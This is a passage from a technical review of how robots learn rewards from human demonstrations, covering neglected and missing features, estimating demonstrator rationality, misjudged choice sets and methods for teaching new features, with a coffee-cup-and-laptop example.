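The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a Franka arm by hand, and told them in advance that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. The robot started with a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person. Each participant gave three new demonstrations for each of these two problems under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried out the motion it currently estimated to be best. In the third, it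 named the feature it was uncertain about.

| What the robot did first | How it fitted the new demonstrations | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | Same β for both batches | −0.018 |
| Showed its current motion | Same β for both batches | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | Different β for each batch | +0.021 |
| Named the feature | Same β for both batches | −0.017 |

A value of 1 on this scale is the difference between the best and worst test trajectories, so naming the feature improved the result by about 2% of that range. The gap between naming the feature and giving no guidance was about 4%. These differences are statistically clear but small, and the study doesn't show whether people would notice them in the robot's motion.

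The last row of the table shows that the explanation didn't help unless the robot also changed β. When the researchers used different β values in all three conditions, the remaining differences were no longer statistically significant, although they still favoured the explanation. The explanation therefore seems to help mainly by giving the robot a good reason to assume what the person was attending to, which it would otherwise have to guess. Participants who had only watched the robot's motion often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

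The explanation did change how people moved. Their average distance from the laptop was almost the same as without guidance, but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 to 0.137. Merker and colleagues attribute this to people interpreting the statement that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop in two ways. Some people demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The true reward in the study always favoured more distance, so it penalised the first group even if they wanted a moderate distance. A request such as "show me the closest you would be comfortable with" might avoid this confusion.

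People also became less consistent about the features the robot hadn't named. When it asked about the person, for example, the spread in distance from the laptop was more than three times as large as without guidance. This fits with giving those features a low β in the second batch. It also means that a robot shouldn't copy a targeted demonstration as an example of the whole task.

The robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the request and the fitting but not whether the robot could identify the neglected feature itself. A robot that picked the wrong feature would discount good evidence about something the person had attended to, and it would keep treating variation in the neglected feature as a sign that the person didn't care about it.

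Naming the feature didn't measurably reduce the participants' workload. Five of them preferred it, five preferred watching the robot's motion first, and two preferred no guidance.

### When low variation doesn't mean care

ASQ uses high variance to identify neglected features, but a neglected feature can also have low variance. If boxes on both sides of the table leave only a narrow gap, every demonstration passes the laptop at about the same distance, whether or not the person has noticed the laptop. Merker and colleagues list this kind of limited coverage as a cause of underspecified features, but their variance test would classify the laptop as well attended, so the robot wouldn't ask about it.

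A robot could detect this problem by simulating the reference demonstrators in the same cramped scene. If attentive and inattentive demonstrators produce similar variances there, the robot can't tell from the real demonstrations which kind the person is, and someone has to move the objects. *K-VIL* (2022), which extracts geometric constraints from recordings, similarly depends on the objects' positions or shapes varying between demonstrations.

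Habit can also reduce variation. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* reports that, with practice, people settle on a standard path, and how much each part of the movement varies depends less on whether it matters to the task. Someone who has carried the cup along the same line fifty times may look careful about everything near it. Early demonstrations may therefore be more useful for this diagnosis than later, smoother ones.

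High variance is also imperfect evidence of neglect, because a person may still be controlling a feature that varies more than the others. In *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013) studied people holding an object still with three fingers and found that they actively controlled even the variables that had no bearing on the task.

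### Neglect or indifference?

Even if the robot correctly diagnoses high variance, it still doesn't know whether the person cares about the feature. ASQ relies mostly on the language model to remove features that people are unlikely to care about. But the model estimates what a typical person would want, and it is prompted to reject a feature when its importance is unclear. The robot may therefore ignore a bowl on the table and never ask about it, even if the bowl is an heirloom. For safety, it seems better to keep features of unclear importance and accept a few unnecessary questions.

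The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who doesn't mind coffee near an old laptop may start keeping the coffee away once the robot asks them to focus on the laptop, because they assume they should. The study couldn't test for this because the researchers had told participants that all four objectives mattered. Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations. That question should probably come first, since it takes a few seconds and addresses the ambiguity directly.

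Sometimes a robot can distinguish neglect from preference without asking. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated someone crossing mazes in which some apparent walls had gaps. The person preferred a pink goal but hadn't noticed the gaps, so in two of three mazes they could reach only the yellow goal. Standard IRL inferred with high confidence that they preferred yellow. A model that inferred both the reward and what the person had noticed identified pink as the preferred goal, and the judgments of 100 human observers were closer to this model's than to standard IRL's.

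This worked because in the third maze, where the person could reach pink without using a gap, someone who overlooked a gap would behave differently from someone who preferred yellow. The same approach wouldn't help with the coffee task, because someone who overlooked a laptop would behave the same in every room as someone who didn't care about it.

If the robot already knows the reward, it can estimate what a person tends to overlook. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, did this for simulated drivers who tended to ignore ice, traffic cones or parked cars. They recovered the tendencies for ice and cones well but were less accurate for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually attended to the cars whatever their tendency. In one scenario, standard IRL failed to reproduce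 a driver who tended to ignore ice, even with an extra reward for driving on it. A home robot could use such estimates to decide which objects to ask about. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

### Other ways to ask

Someone who struggled to watch the laptop the first time may struggle again, so *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot shows two simulated motions and the person picks one. Before the first question, the robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Its questions then focus on the neglected features because it is most uncertain about those.

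In simulation, starting from this prior instead of the uncorrected posterior improved the normalised reward by an average of 13% after five questions. In a study with 12 people, the prior and an explanation of what to focus on both improved the result, and combining them worked best. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for the people who had guided the arm in the ASQ study. Overall workload was also lower, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

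In this study, the robot was also told correctly which features the person had neglected. In simulation, it sometimes classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected and discarded what it had learned about that feature, so it started with a worse reward until the answers replaced the lost information. Explanations can also direct attention too narrowly. When only one feature was neglected, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then fell, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. A robot should therefore ask broader questions once it has a rough estimate of the neglected feature's weight.

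*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that when someone chooses each of two options half the time, the options may be equally good, or the difference may be hard to notice. When attention is weak, the number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows with 1/β², where β measures the person's attention, so halving attention quadruples the number of answers. Asking better questions doesn't make up for attention that stays low.

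The same point applies to methods that choose where a demonstration should start. Villin and colleagues needed up to five times fewer demonstrations when their algorithm chose the conditions for each one, but a person who never looks at the laptop will neglect it wherever the demonstration starts.

Spoken instructions can direct the robot's attention instead of the person's. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person might say "stay away from the laptop" while demonstrating. A language model marks which parts of the state the instruction concerns, and training penalises the reward model for reacting to the rest. If the person says only "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. This comparison would be less reliable if the person had neglected the laptop, since the path might not bend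 around it. The method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that use language.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person correct the robot by moving a laptop instead of the robot's arm. Pulling the arm away from the laptop also lengthens the arm's path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. If the robot's motion stays fixed while the person moves one object, only that object can explain the change. In a test with a harmless cup beside the laptop, no model learned from arm movements alone that the laptop was what mattered, but one model learned this from edits to the scene. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it isn't yet clear how ordinary users would make them.

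Training people before they demonstrate could prevent some of the neglect. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) used augmented reality to show novices which variations in their demonstrations made a robot fail. In a study of 20 people, robots taught by trained participants had a success rate at moving blocks that was 63 percentage points higher on average. Two months later, the trained group still had a 24-point advantage on a new obstacle-avoidance task. Nobody has yet tested whether the training also makes people more consistent about unstated preferences, such as how far the robot should stay from a laptop.

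## When the robot lacks the feature that matters

A robot can ask about a neglected feature only if that feature is on its list, and Merker and colleagues assume that the list is complete. A designer who never thought about laptops might give the robot features for path length, cup height and tilt but none for closeness to a laptop. The feature set is then misspecified, so no choice of weights expresses what the person wants. Keeping a full posterior doesn't protect the robot from this, because Bayes' rule only weighs the available explanations against one another and can favor one even when none is adequate.

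### More demonstrations, more confidence in the wrong feature

In the example with three routes, suppose the laptop's screen is up. Route A goes over it, B passes lower, and C stays just above the table. A robot that measures cup height but not closeness to the laptop could then record heights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the same values that closeness had. After one demonstration of B, the posterior therefore has the same values as before, but the most probable hypothesis is now that the person cares equally about length and height. After three demonstrations, that hypothesis has a probability of 0.89.

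Then someone folds the screen down. Route A no longer has to climb, but it still goes over the laptop.

| Route | Length | Height | Closeness to laptop (not measured) | Cost under equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.06 |
| C | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.27 |

The robot takes route A and carries the coffee over the laptop. A is also the best route for someone who cares only about length, so careful, consistent demonstrations make the robot more confident, wrongly, that the person would want A. It is 74% sure after one demonstration and 92% sure after three.

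A robot can also become nearly certain of an explanation that fits badly. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that the person cares only about length or only about height, and keeps β at 5. After ten demonstrations of B, it is 98% sure that the person cares only about height. Yet someone who cared only about height would take C 72% of the time, and would have less than a two in a million chance of taking B ten times in a row. The robot is still confident because the posterior measures only how the two hypotheses compare, and the length-only hypothesis fits even worse.

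*The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that when none of a finite list of hypotheses is true, the posterior still concentrates on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced the data. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that this closest hypothesis may not be meaningful. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) reviews a more positive interpretation, in which the posterior is the best compromise between staying near the prior and fitting the data. This gives the posterior a clear meaning even when every hypothesis is false, but a robot that acts on a compromise between bad explanations can still spill coffee on a keyboard.

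Mehta and Losey tested the effect of removing a feature. They simulated 500 people who gave different weights to a robot arm's height above a table, its distance from a bowl, and its distance from a ball. Each person gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two motions they preferred. When given all three features, a Bayesian learner called DemPref did better than Mehta and Losey's own method, which uses no predefined features. With one feature missing, DemPref got worse as people answered more questions, because it fitted every answer to the two features it had.

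A missing feature does less harm if the setting stays the same. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), a learner watched players of a simple game but had only four of the five features that determined their choices. Its predictions of their behaviour still improved with more data. The robot is in a similar position while the screen is up, when height is a good substitute for closeness.

### Using a low β as a warning

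Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot infer β together with the weights instead of fixing it. If the robot has the right features, some θ should make the person look careful, with a high β. If the feature that matters is missing, the person may look almost random under every θ, and the robot can treat that as a warning. The update is

P(θ, β | trajectory) ∝ P(trajectory | θ, β) · P(θ, β).

Suppose the robot gives β values of 0, 1 and 5 equal prior probability and watches the person take route B three times. If length is its only feature, the probability of seeing B three times is 0.18³ ≈ 0.006 at β = 5, compared with 0.039 at β = 1 and 0.037 at β = 0. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives the first row of the table. The second row is for a robot that also has the closeness feature and weighs it equally with length.

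| Features | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Length and closeness, equal weights | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Without the closeness feature, the robot finds it unlikely that the person is choosing carefully. With it, careful choice is the best explanation.

Inferring β also reduces false confidence about θ. In the example with ten demonstrations and two bad hypotheses, the probability that the person cares only about height falls from 98% to 61%, and the robot gives β = 5 a probability of only 2%. The more probability the robot gives to low values of β, the closer its beliefs about θ stay to the prior.

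Most methods still fix β, though, and Bajgar and colleagues leave inferring it jointly with the Q-values to future work.

### Demonstrations with a cup, a table and a laptop

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a task in which a seven-joint arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency (the sum of squared velocities), distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. It considered 19 unit-length weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

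Three single demonstrations show how the posterior behaves:

- A computer-generated demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible put most of the probability on the correct weights and the highest β.
- A real person's attempt at the same thing also pointed to the correct weights, but with a lower β and a more spread-out posterior.
- A computer-generated demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, left the probability spread almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors at the lowest values of β.

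The last demonstration was perfect for its own objective. It looked random only because the robot couldn't represent that objective.

The researchers then asked 12 people to guide the arm. When they were told to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop, which lowered the most probable β for all 12 combined to about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. The posterior still identified the laptop. When they were told to keep the cup away from the person's body, β was low under every hypothesis, and lower still after all 12 demonstrations.

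The test failed for some demonstrations when people started from a different position. They were again protecting their own bodies, but some of their routes happened to stay well away from the laptop. From one such route, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their body, which passed near the laptop, so the robot inferred a low β. When the robot used all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was lower than in the laptop task, but the posterior still leaned towards avoiding the laptop.

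The same thing happens when cup height stands in for closeness to a laptop. With the screen up, the values are identical, so the robot gives β = 5 a probability of 0.69 under equal weights and has no evidence of a problem. A high β therefore doesn't show that the robot's explanation is right, although a low β can reveal that it has no good explanation.

Changing the scene can reveal the substitution. If the person takes B three more times with the screen down, the robot sees them choose a route that is both longer and higher than A. On those three demonstrations alone, β = 5 gets only 7% to 9% under each of the three hypotheses. So it seems worth asking for demonstrations with the furniture and objects rearranged, even when β is already high.

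### Stopping, ignoring or falling back on the prior

Bobu and colleagues suggest several ways for a robot to respond to a low β. One is to stop and ask for help if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. With length as the only feature, the most probable β in the example is 1, so any threshold between 1 and 5 would make the robot ask. They suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated trajectories.

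The robot can also discard the input and carry on. This prevents it from learning something false, but it is a poor response to a safety warning. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop that the robot has no feature for, and the robot discards the push, the arm will resume its path over the keyboard.

A more gradual option is to plan for the lowest expected cost under the joint posterior:

min over trajectories of E[θ·φ].

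If all the probability is on β = 0, the robot plans as if there had been no demonstration. If one θ explains the demonstration perfectly, the robot plans for that θ. In intermediate cases, it mixes the two. A variant multiplies the cost by β inside the expectation, so hypotheses that explain the input well get more weight. Falling back on the prior is safe only if the prior already produces cautious behaviour. A prior over length and height doesn't, because no combination of those features generally keeps the cup away from a laptop.

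Stopping to ask is probably the best default for safety limits. It takes a few seconds, and the person can say what the robot has overlooked. The other options are better suited to preferences about style or convenience, where the main risk is that the robot learns something silly.

### Ignoring a push that makes no sense

The method began with physical corrections, where a person pushes the moving arm. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) observed that a push meant to correct something the robot doesn't model looks like an inefficient way of achieving anything it does model. Suppose the robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for the cup's angle. A person who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, while a person who wants it upright twists the arm and may lower the cup a little by accident.

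A robot can't recompute a full posterior while someone is pushing it, so the 2020 paper estimates β separately for each push:

β ≈ k / [2c(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and c is a fixed weight on effort. If someone pushes with a strength of 5 where 4.9 would have been enough, the squares of the two strengths differ by about 1. If 3 would have been enough, they differ by 16, so the estimated β is about one-sixteenth as large.

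The robot converts this estimate into a probability p that one of its features explains the push. To do so, it compares the estimate with those from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then updates the weights by

new θ = old θ − α · p · (features after the push − features before),

where α sets the size of the step. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1 and learned from every push.

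Bobu and colleagues collected the earlier pushes from another 12 people. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct something the robot had no feature for still changed its existing features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned preferences that nobody had.

Another 12 people then compared the new method with one that used a fixed β. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the feature that the person needed to correct in only one task of each pair. The researchers showed everyone the same motion to teach, and participants didn't know how either method worked.

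| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the actual and desired feature totals | No significant difference between methods (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights moved during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), including less need to undo their own corrections. They reported no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This makes sense because the method only prevents additional errors. A robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle still doesn't know how to hold the cup until someone supplies the missing feature.

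### A missing feature or a clumsy person?

A low β can also mean that the person is clumsy. Suppose someone cares only about length but struggles with the arm, and takes routes A, B and C once each. A robot whose only feature is length would then assign β = 5 a probability of 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the careful person who took B three times because of the laptop. A threshold on β would treat the two people alike, although the clumsy one may need more practice and the careful one needs a robot with another feature.

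β doesn't capture whether demonstrations deviate in the same way each time. Consistent deviation suggests a preference the robot can't represent, since a clumsy person's errors tend to vary. If length is the only feature, route B's probability never exceeds 34%, whatever β is, so ten Bs in a row would have at most a 1 in 48,000 chance. A robot could notice this by comparing its demonstrations with ones simulated from its own model. The check would still miss the substitution of height for closeness, because a model that uses height predicts route B.

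A low β can also result from a wrong model of how people choose. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β doesn't distinguish this from a missing feature. In one of their tasks, the table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table over the whole trajectory, so the best demonstration lowers the cup to the table immediately and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually. Although the robot had the right feature, a single demonstration left it unsure of the objective. With all 12 demonstrations, it found the correct weights and a reasonably high β.

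Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show theoretically that even a very mild error in the model of human choice can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a similar worst-case result but more encouraging results for typical cases. Across experiments with several biases and environments, the reward error consistently fell as the model of the person improved. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to demonstrators who don't behave as the model assumes, but these guarantees include an extra error that is proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is and that more demonstrations don't remove.

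Giving the robot more features makes a missing one harder to detect. If length is its only feature, only route A can be the best. Once the robot also has height, A is best for someone who cares only about length, B for someone who weighs the two equally, and C for someone who cares only about height. Whichever route the person repeats, some hypothesis explains it with a high β. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with expressive models and see more varied data as the only solution. A wrong hypothesis can fit one demonstration by chance but is less likely to fit twenty in different rooms.

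Extra features may do little harm to what the robot learns. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), a method that infers another agent's reward still beat its baseline with two or five irrelevant features added. A designer who judges a feature set only by performance could therefore keep adding to it without noticing that the warning has become less sensitive.

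### Trusting the person and questioning the recording

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, May 2026) avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the person knows what they are doing. It studies medical records, where doctors act on information that nobody wrote down. In its example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. But the records fit equally well with every decision being right and a measurement being missing.

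The method first fits one reward to all the recorded behaviour and freezes it. For each recording, it then looks for the smallest adjustment to that reward that would make the person's actions look nearly optimal. A large average adjustment suggests that important information is missing.

They tested this in simulated navigation tasks where the demonstrator could see a hidden signal and the learner could not. When one signal determined whether to turn left or right, ordinary IRL predicted 67.9% of the actions around the junction correctly, and the adjusted reward matched 99.6%. The average adjustment was 1.2 in this task, 1.1 when one signal controlled two turns, and 2.7 when each turn had its own signal. The adjustment therefore grew with the amount of hidden information, and it was concentrated around the junctions where that information mattered.

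In a cancer treatment simulator, the adjustment grew from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's measurements. In real intensive care records, it was 13.66 when the learner saw only the time, and adding measurements that hardly predicted treatment lowered it only to 13.56. With all the recorded measurements, it fell to 5.63. Some of that 5.63 may reflect information that doctors had at the bedside, but it could also reflect ordinary disagreement or error, because the method attributes every unexplained decision to missing information.

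For a coffee-carrying robot, this approach would be most useful if the laptop moved between demonstrations. The cup would then turn left in one recording and right in another from the same position, and the adjustments would show where the choice depended on something the robot hadn't recorded. If the laptop never moved, a flexible reward could penalise its spot on the table, and the missing feature would go unnoticed. Benac and colleagues also caution that the method may be hard to use when each state contains many numbers, as it does for a robot arm.

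### Options the person never had

A robot with every relevant feature can still learn the wrong weights if it misjudges which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

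Suppose the robot has its closeness feature again, and the person cares only about keeping coffee away from the laptop. They would prefer route C but can't reach far enough to guide the arm along it, so they choose B three times. If the robot assumes C was available, it assigns 8% probability to the true weights and 89% to equal weights. If it knew the choice was between A and B, it would assign 68% to the true weights. Inferring β doesn't reveal the error, because equal weights explain three choices of B well.

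Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of error in four simulated grids containing lava. The simulated person chose the best demonstration from one set of trajectories, while the robot assumed they had chosen from another. Regret is how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the correct set, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Options the robot assumed, compared with the real ones | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
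|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option the robot knows about. In one case, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the worse alternative and believed that shorter routes with less lava had been available. It therefore inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of their actual preference.

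The same could happen on the table. Suppose boxes block B and C, so the person has to choose between A and a route that almost touches the keyboard, and they take A three times. If the robot's model includes neither the boxes nor the route near the keyboard, the robot assigns a 98% probability to the person caring only about route length.

The first two rows of the table cancel out by symmetry. If the person would give the same demonstration from either set, swapping the robot's set with the person's exactly reverses the regret, so the average is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. Real errors are rarely so balanced. When Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, the robot wrongly assumed that the person had rejected a lava-free route that ended elsewhere, and the regret was 0.666.

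Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people have too many options rather than too few, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards too few. In their example, someone wants to keep a coffee cup upright but, using a joystick, can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have spilled none infers that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot can become certain of the wrong reward if it assumes too many options, but at worst learns nothing if it assumes too few.

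Their proof holds only if the person always chooses the best of the options they have. When people choose with some randomness, assuming too few options can also mislead the robot. For instance, leaving route C out of the trajectory sample made the laptop-only hypothesis the most probable after one demonstration of B. The two papers' findings about confidence also conflict, since Freedman and colleagues found that robots tended to be overconfident when they assumed too few options.

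The robot can't learn a person's options just by waiting for more demonstrations, because people demonstrate what they want, not everything they can do. In an example with two possible motions and β = 5, Jonnavittula and Losey calculate at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations. Their method instead generates alternatives that the person could probably have managed, by adding small errors to the demonstration, using fewer commands, or holding each command for longer. The robot then infers which reward would make the demonstration better than these alternatives.

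The researchers tested this with ten people who steered a seven-joint arm with a joystick. In one task, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup, so nobody could keep it level. Standard Bayesian IRL learned to copy the tilt. The new method learned weights closer to the true ones and produced motions closer to what people wanted. The study favoured the new method because the researchers designed every task so that participants couldn't demonstrate what they meant.

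When people guide an arm by hand, Jonnavittula and Losey's advice is probably the better starting point, because limited reach and awkward joints often rule out the best route. If the advice is wrong in the laptop example, the robot overestimates how much distance the person wants, which is safer than underestimating it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot could also check its assumptions with the person. After a demonstration of route B, it could ask whether they would have gone farther from the laptop if the arm could have moved that way.

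## How a robot can acquire missing features

A low β can indicate that a robot's features don't explain what a person is doing, but it doesn't provide the missing feature. The robot can have the person teach it the feature or ask a language model for it. It can also learn the reward or the forbidden region directly, without named features. Every option requires the robot to measure the laptop's position, because it can't learn to avoid an object it doesn't record.

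### Teaching one feature at a time

When a person demonstrates a whole task, the robot has to infer both which features matter to them and how they trade those features off. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) separates these two problems. The robot asks the person for feature traces, which are short movements along which the missing feature only decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person puts the gripper directly above it and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. This is harmless when the gripper holds an empty cup, and it covers the states that careful demonstrations leave out.

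The robot then trains a small neural network to compute φ for any state. For two states s and s′ on a trace, the network implies that

P(s has the higher value) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))].

Training pushes this probability towards 1 whenever s comes before s′ on the same trace. It pushes the probability towards 1/2 when s and s′ are both starting points or both end points of two different traces, so that every trace runs between the same high and low values. The person never has to give any numerical values. Traces in the experiments averaged 31 states, which gives 465 ordered pairs per trace and 4,650 for ten traces. The end points also set the radius L around the laptop, which a designer would otherwise have to choose.

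The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then goes back to the input it couldn't explain and updates the weights.

On a seven-joint arm, four expert traces were enough to teach the robot height above the table or closeness to a laptop. Ten traces produced good versions of most of the six features tested, but missed the finer detail of the feature that penalises passing between two objects.

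Bobu and colleagues compared this approach with a deep network that learned the whole reward at once from demonstrations. Both methods had the same two features and lacked a third, and the deep network had more data. On 10,000 random arm positions, the reward built from a taught feature was closer to the true one at every amount of data. When the robot started with no features, the deep network eventually learned a reward that depended only on height above the table, but it did worse on rewards that combined two or three features.

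Twelve novices then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's. The robot still learned a better reward than the deep network when it added one of these features to two it already had, even though the network had expert demonstrations from the physical arm. It had no reliable advantage over the network when it had to build the whole reward from novice-taught features.

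A taught feature can be slightly wrong, and that error carries over to the weights. In the three-route example, suppose the traces cover one side of the laptop poorly, and the network gives route B a closeness of 0.5 instead of 0.2. After one demonstration of B, equal weights are still the most probable hypothesis, with probability 0.57. But under equal weights, routes A, B and C now score the same, so the robot may carry the coffee along A. Bobu and colleagues suggest estimating β again with the new feature, or showing the person what the robot has learned before accepting it. Either check could catch this error, because the faulty feature makes B look no better than a random choice.

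Participants in the study were also told which feature to teach. Someone who only feels that a motion is uncomfortable might not know what trace to give.

### Learning a reward without named features

Mehta and Losey train a network that maps the state directly to a reward, so the robot doesn't have to identify which feature is missing. The person can demonstrate the task, push the arm to correct it, or rank the robot's motions. For each demonstration, the robot generates smooth random variations of the recorded path and trains the network to score the person's version higher. It also trains the network to score each correction higher than the segment of motion it replaced and higher than variations of the correction. Rankings need no variations, because the person has already compared the motions. The robot trains three such networks and averages their scores. To learn more, it can show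 the person two motions that the networks rank differently.

In a study, 15 people each taught a robot arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup low over a table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. Each participant gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The method came significantly closer to the intended motion than two earlier methods that also learn a reward without named features. It was significantly better than behaviour cloning only at keeping away from the person.

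Learning without named features is a disadvantage when good features are available. Mehta and Losey simulated people who gave 20 demonstrations and corrections, and compared their network with two other methods. One learns weights for a fixed list of features, and the other first learns missing features from traces. The table compares the network's final motion with that of each method.

| Features the robot started with | Keep the cup low | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
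|---|---|---|---|
| All | Similar to both | Similar to fixed list, worse than traces | Worse than both |
| Distance to the goal only | Similar to fixed list, better than traces | Better than both | Better than both |
| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

The method that used traces did worse in most of these comparisons, even though it received ten extra traces for every missing feature. This seems to contradict Bobu and colleagues, but the two tests differ. Bobu and colleagues trained their deep network only on demonstrations and scored the learned rewards on arm positions that were often far from the training data. Mehta and Losey scored the robot's motion on the task the person had just taught. A network may therefore be enough to repeat a task, while a taught feature probably carries over better to a rearranged table, though neither paper tests this directly.

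The network is also harder to inspect than a list of weights, because it has no separate weight for the laptop. A designer can't turn closeness to the laptop into a hard limit, and the robot can't name the feature it is unsure about, as the robot in Merker and colleagues' method can. Disagreement between the three networks gives some measure of uncertainty, but networks trained on the same few inputs can all make the same mistake. Mehta and Losey say they can't guarantee safe behaviour unless the designer adds limits, for instance on speed or workspace. The designer then has to write by hand some of the rules the robot was supposed to infer.

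### Features and common sense from language models

A person can often say in one sentence what a demonstration leaves out. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the feature set after a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model first checks whether the existing features cover the remark. If they don't, it proposes a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It then widens features where the remark implies a broader aim, for example from laptops to all electronics, and removes any that seem irrelevant, such as closeness to a bowl. The robot then learns the feature weights from demonstrations. Widening and removing features both rely on guesses about what the person wants. The person may not mind coffee near a calculator, for example, and may care a lot about the bowl.

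Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, use a language model for the prior instead. They score how acceptable it is to bring a held object within a distance d of another object:

viability = P(distance < d | safe, objects) · P(safe | objects).

The first factor is the likelihood, which is the share of the time that two objects were closer than a distance d. It is measured from seven short videos of a person moving one object around another, and a small neural network extends it to objects that look similar to those in the videos. The second factor is the prior, which comes from ChatGPT. It listed 338 kinds of object found in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages, and rated about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe).

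Bayes' rule would also divide by the overall probability of being within d. Estimating that probability would require recordings of unsafe behaviour, so Chen and colleagues assume that it doesn't depend on the objects and leave it out. The result ranks risks but isn't a calibrated probability of harm. Unlike the posteriors over weights, it also isn't a posterior over what one person wants.

In their robot tests, the arm had to keep far enough from each object for viability to reach 0.1. If the prior for a cup and a laptop is 0.2, the likelihood has to reach 0.5, so the robot keeps at least the median distance from the videos. With a prior of 0.8, the likelihood has to reach only 0.125, and the robot may go closer than the person did for most of the recording. With a prior below 0.1, no distance would ever be enough. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues let the prior rise with distance, replacing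 it with

1 − exp(−0.5d) · (1 − prior),

where d is in metres.

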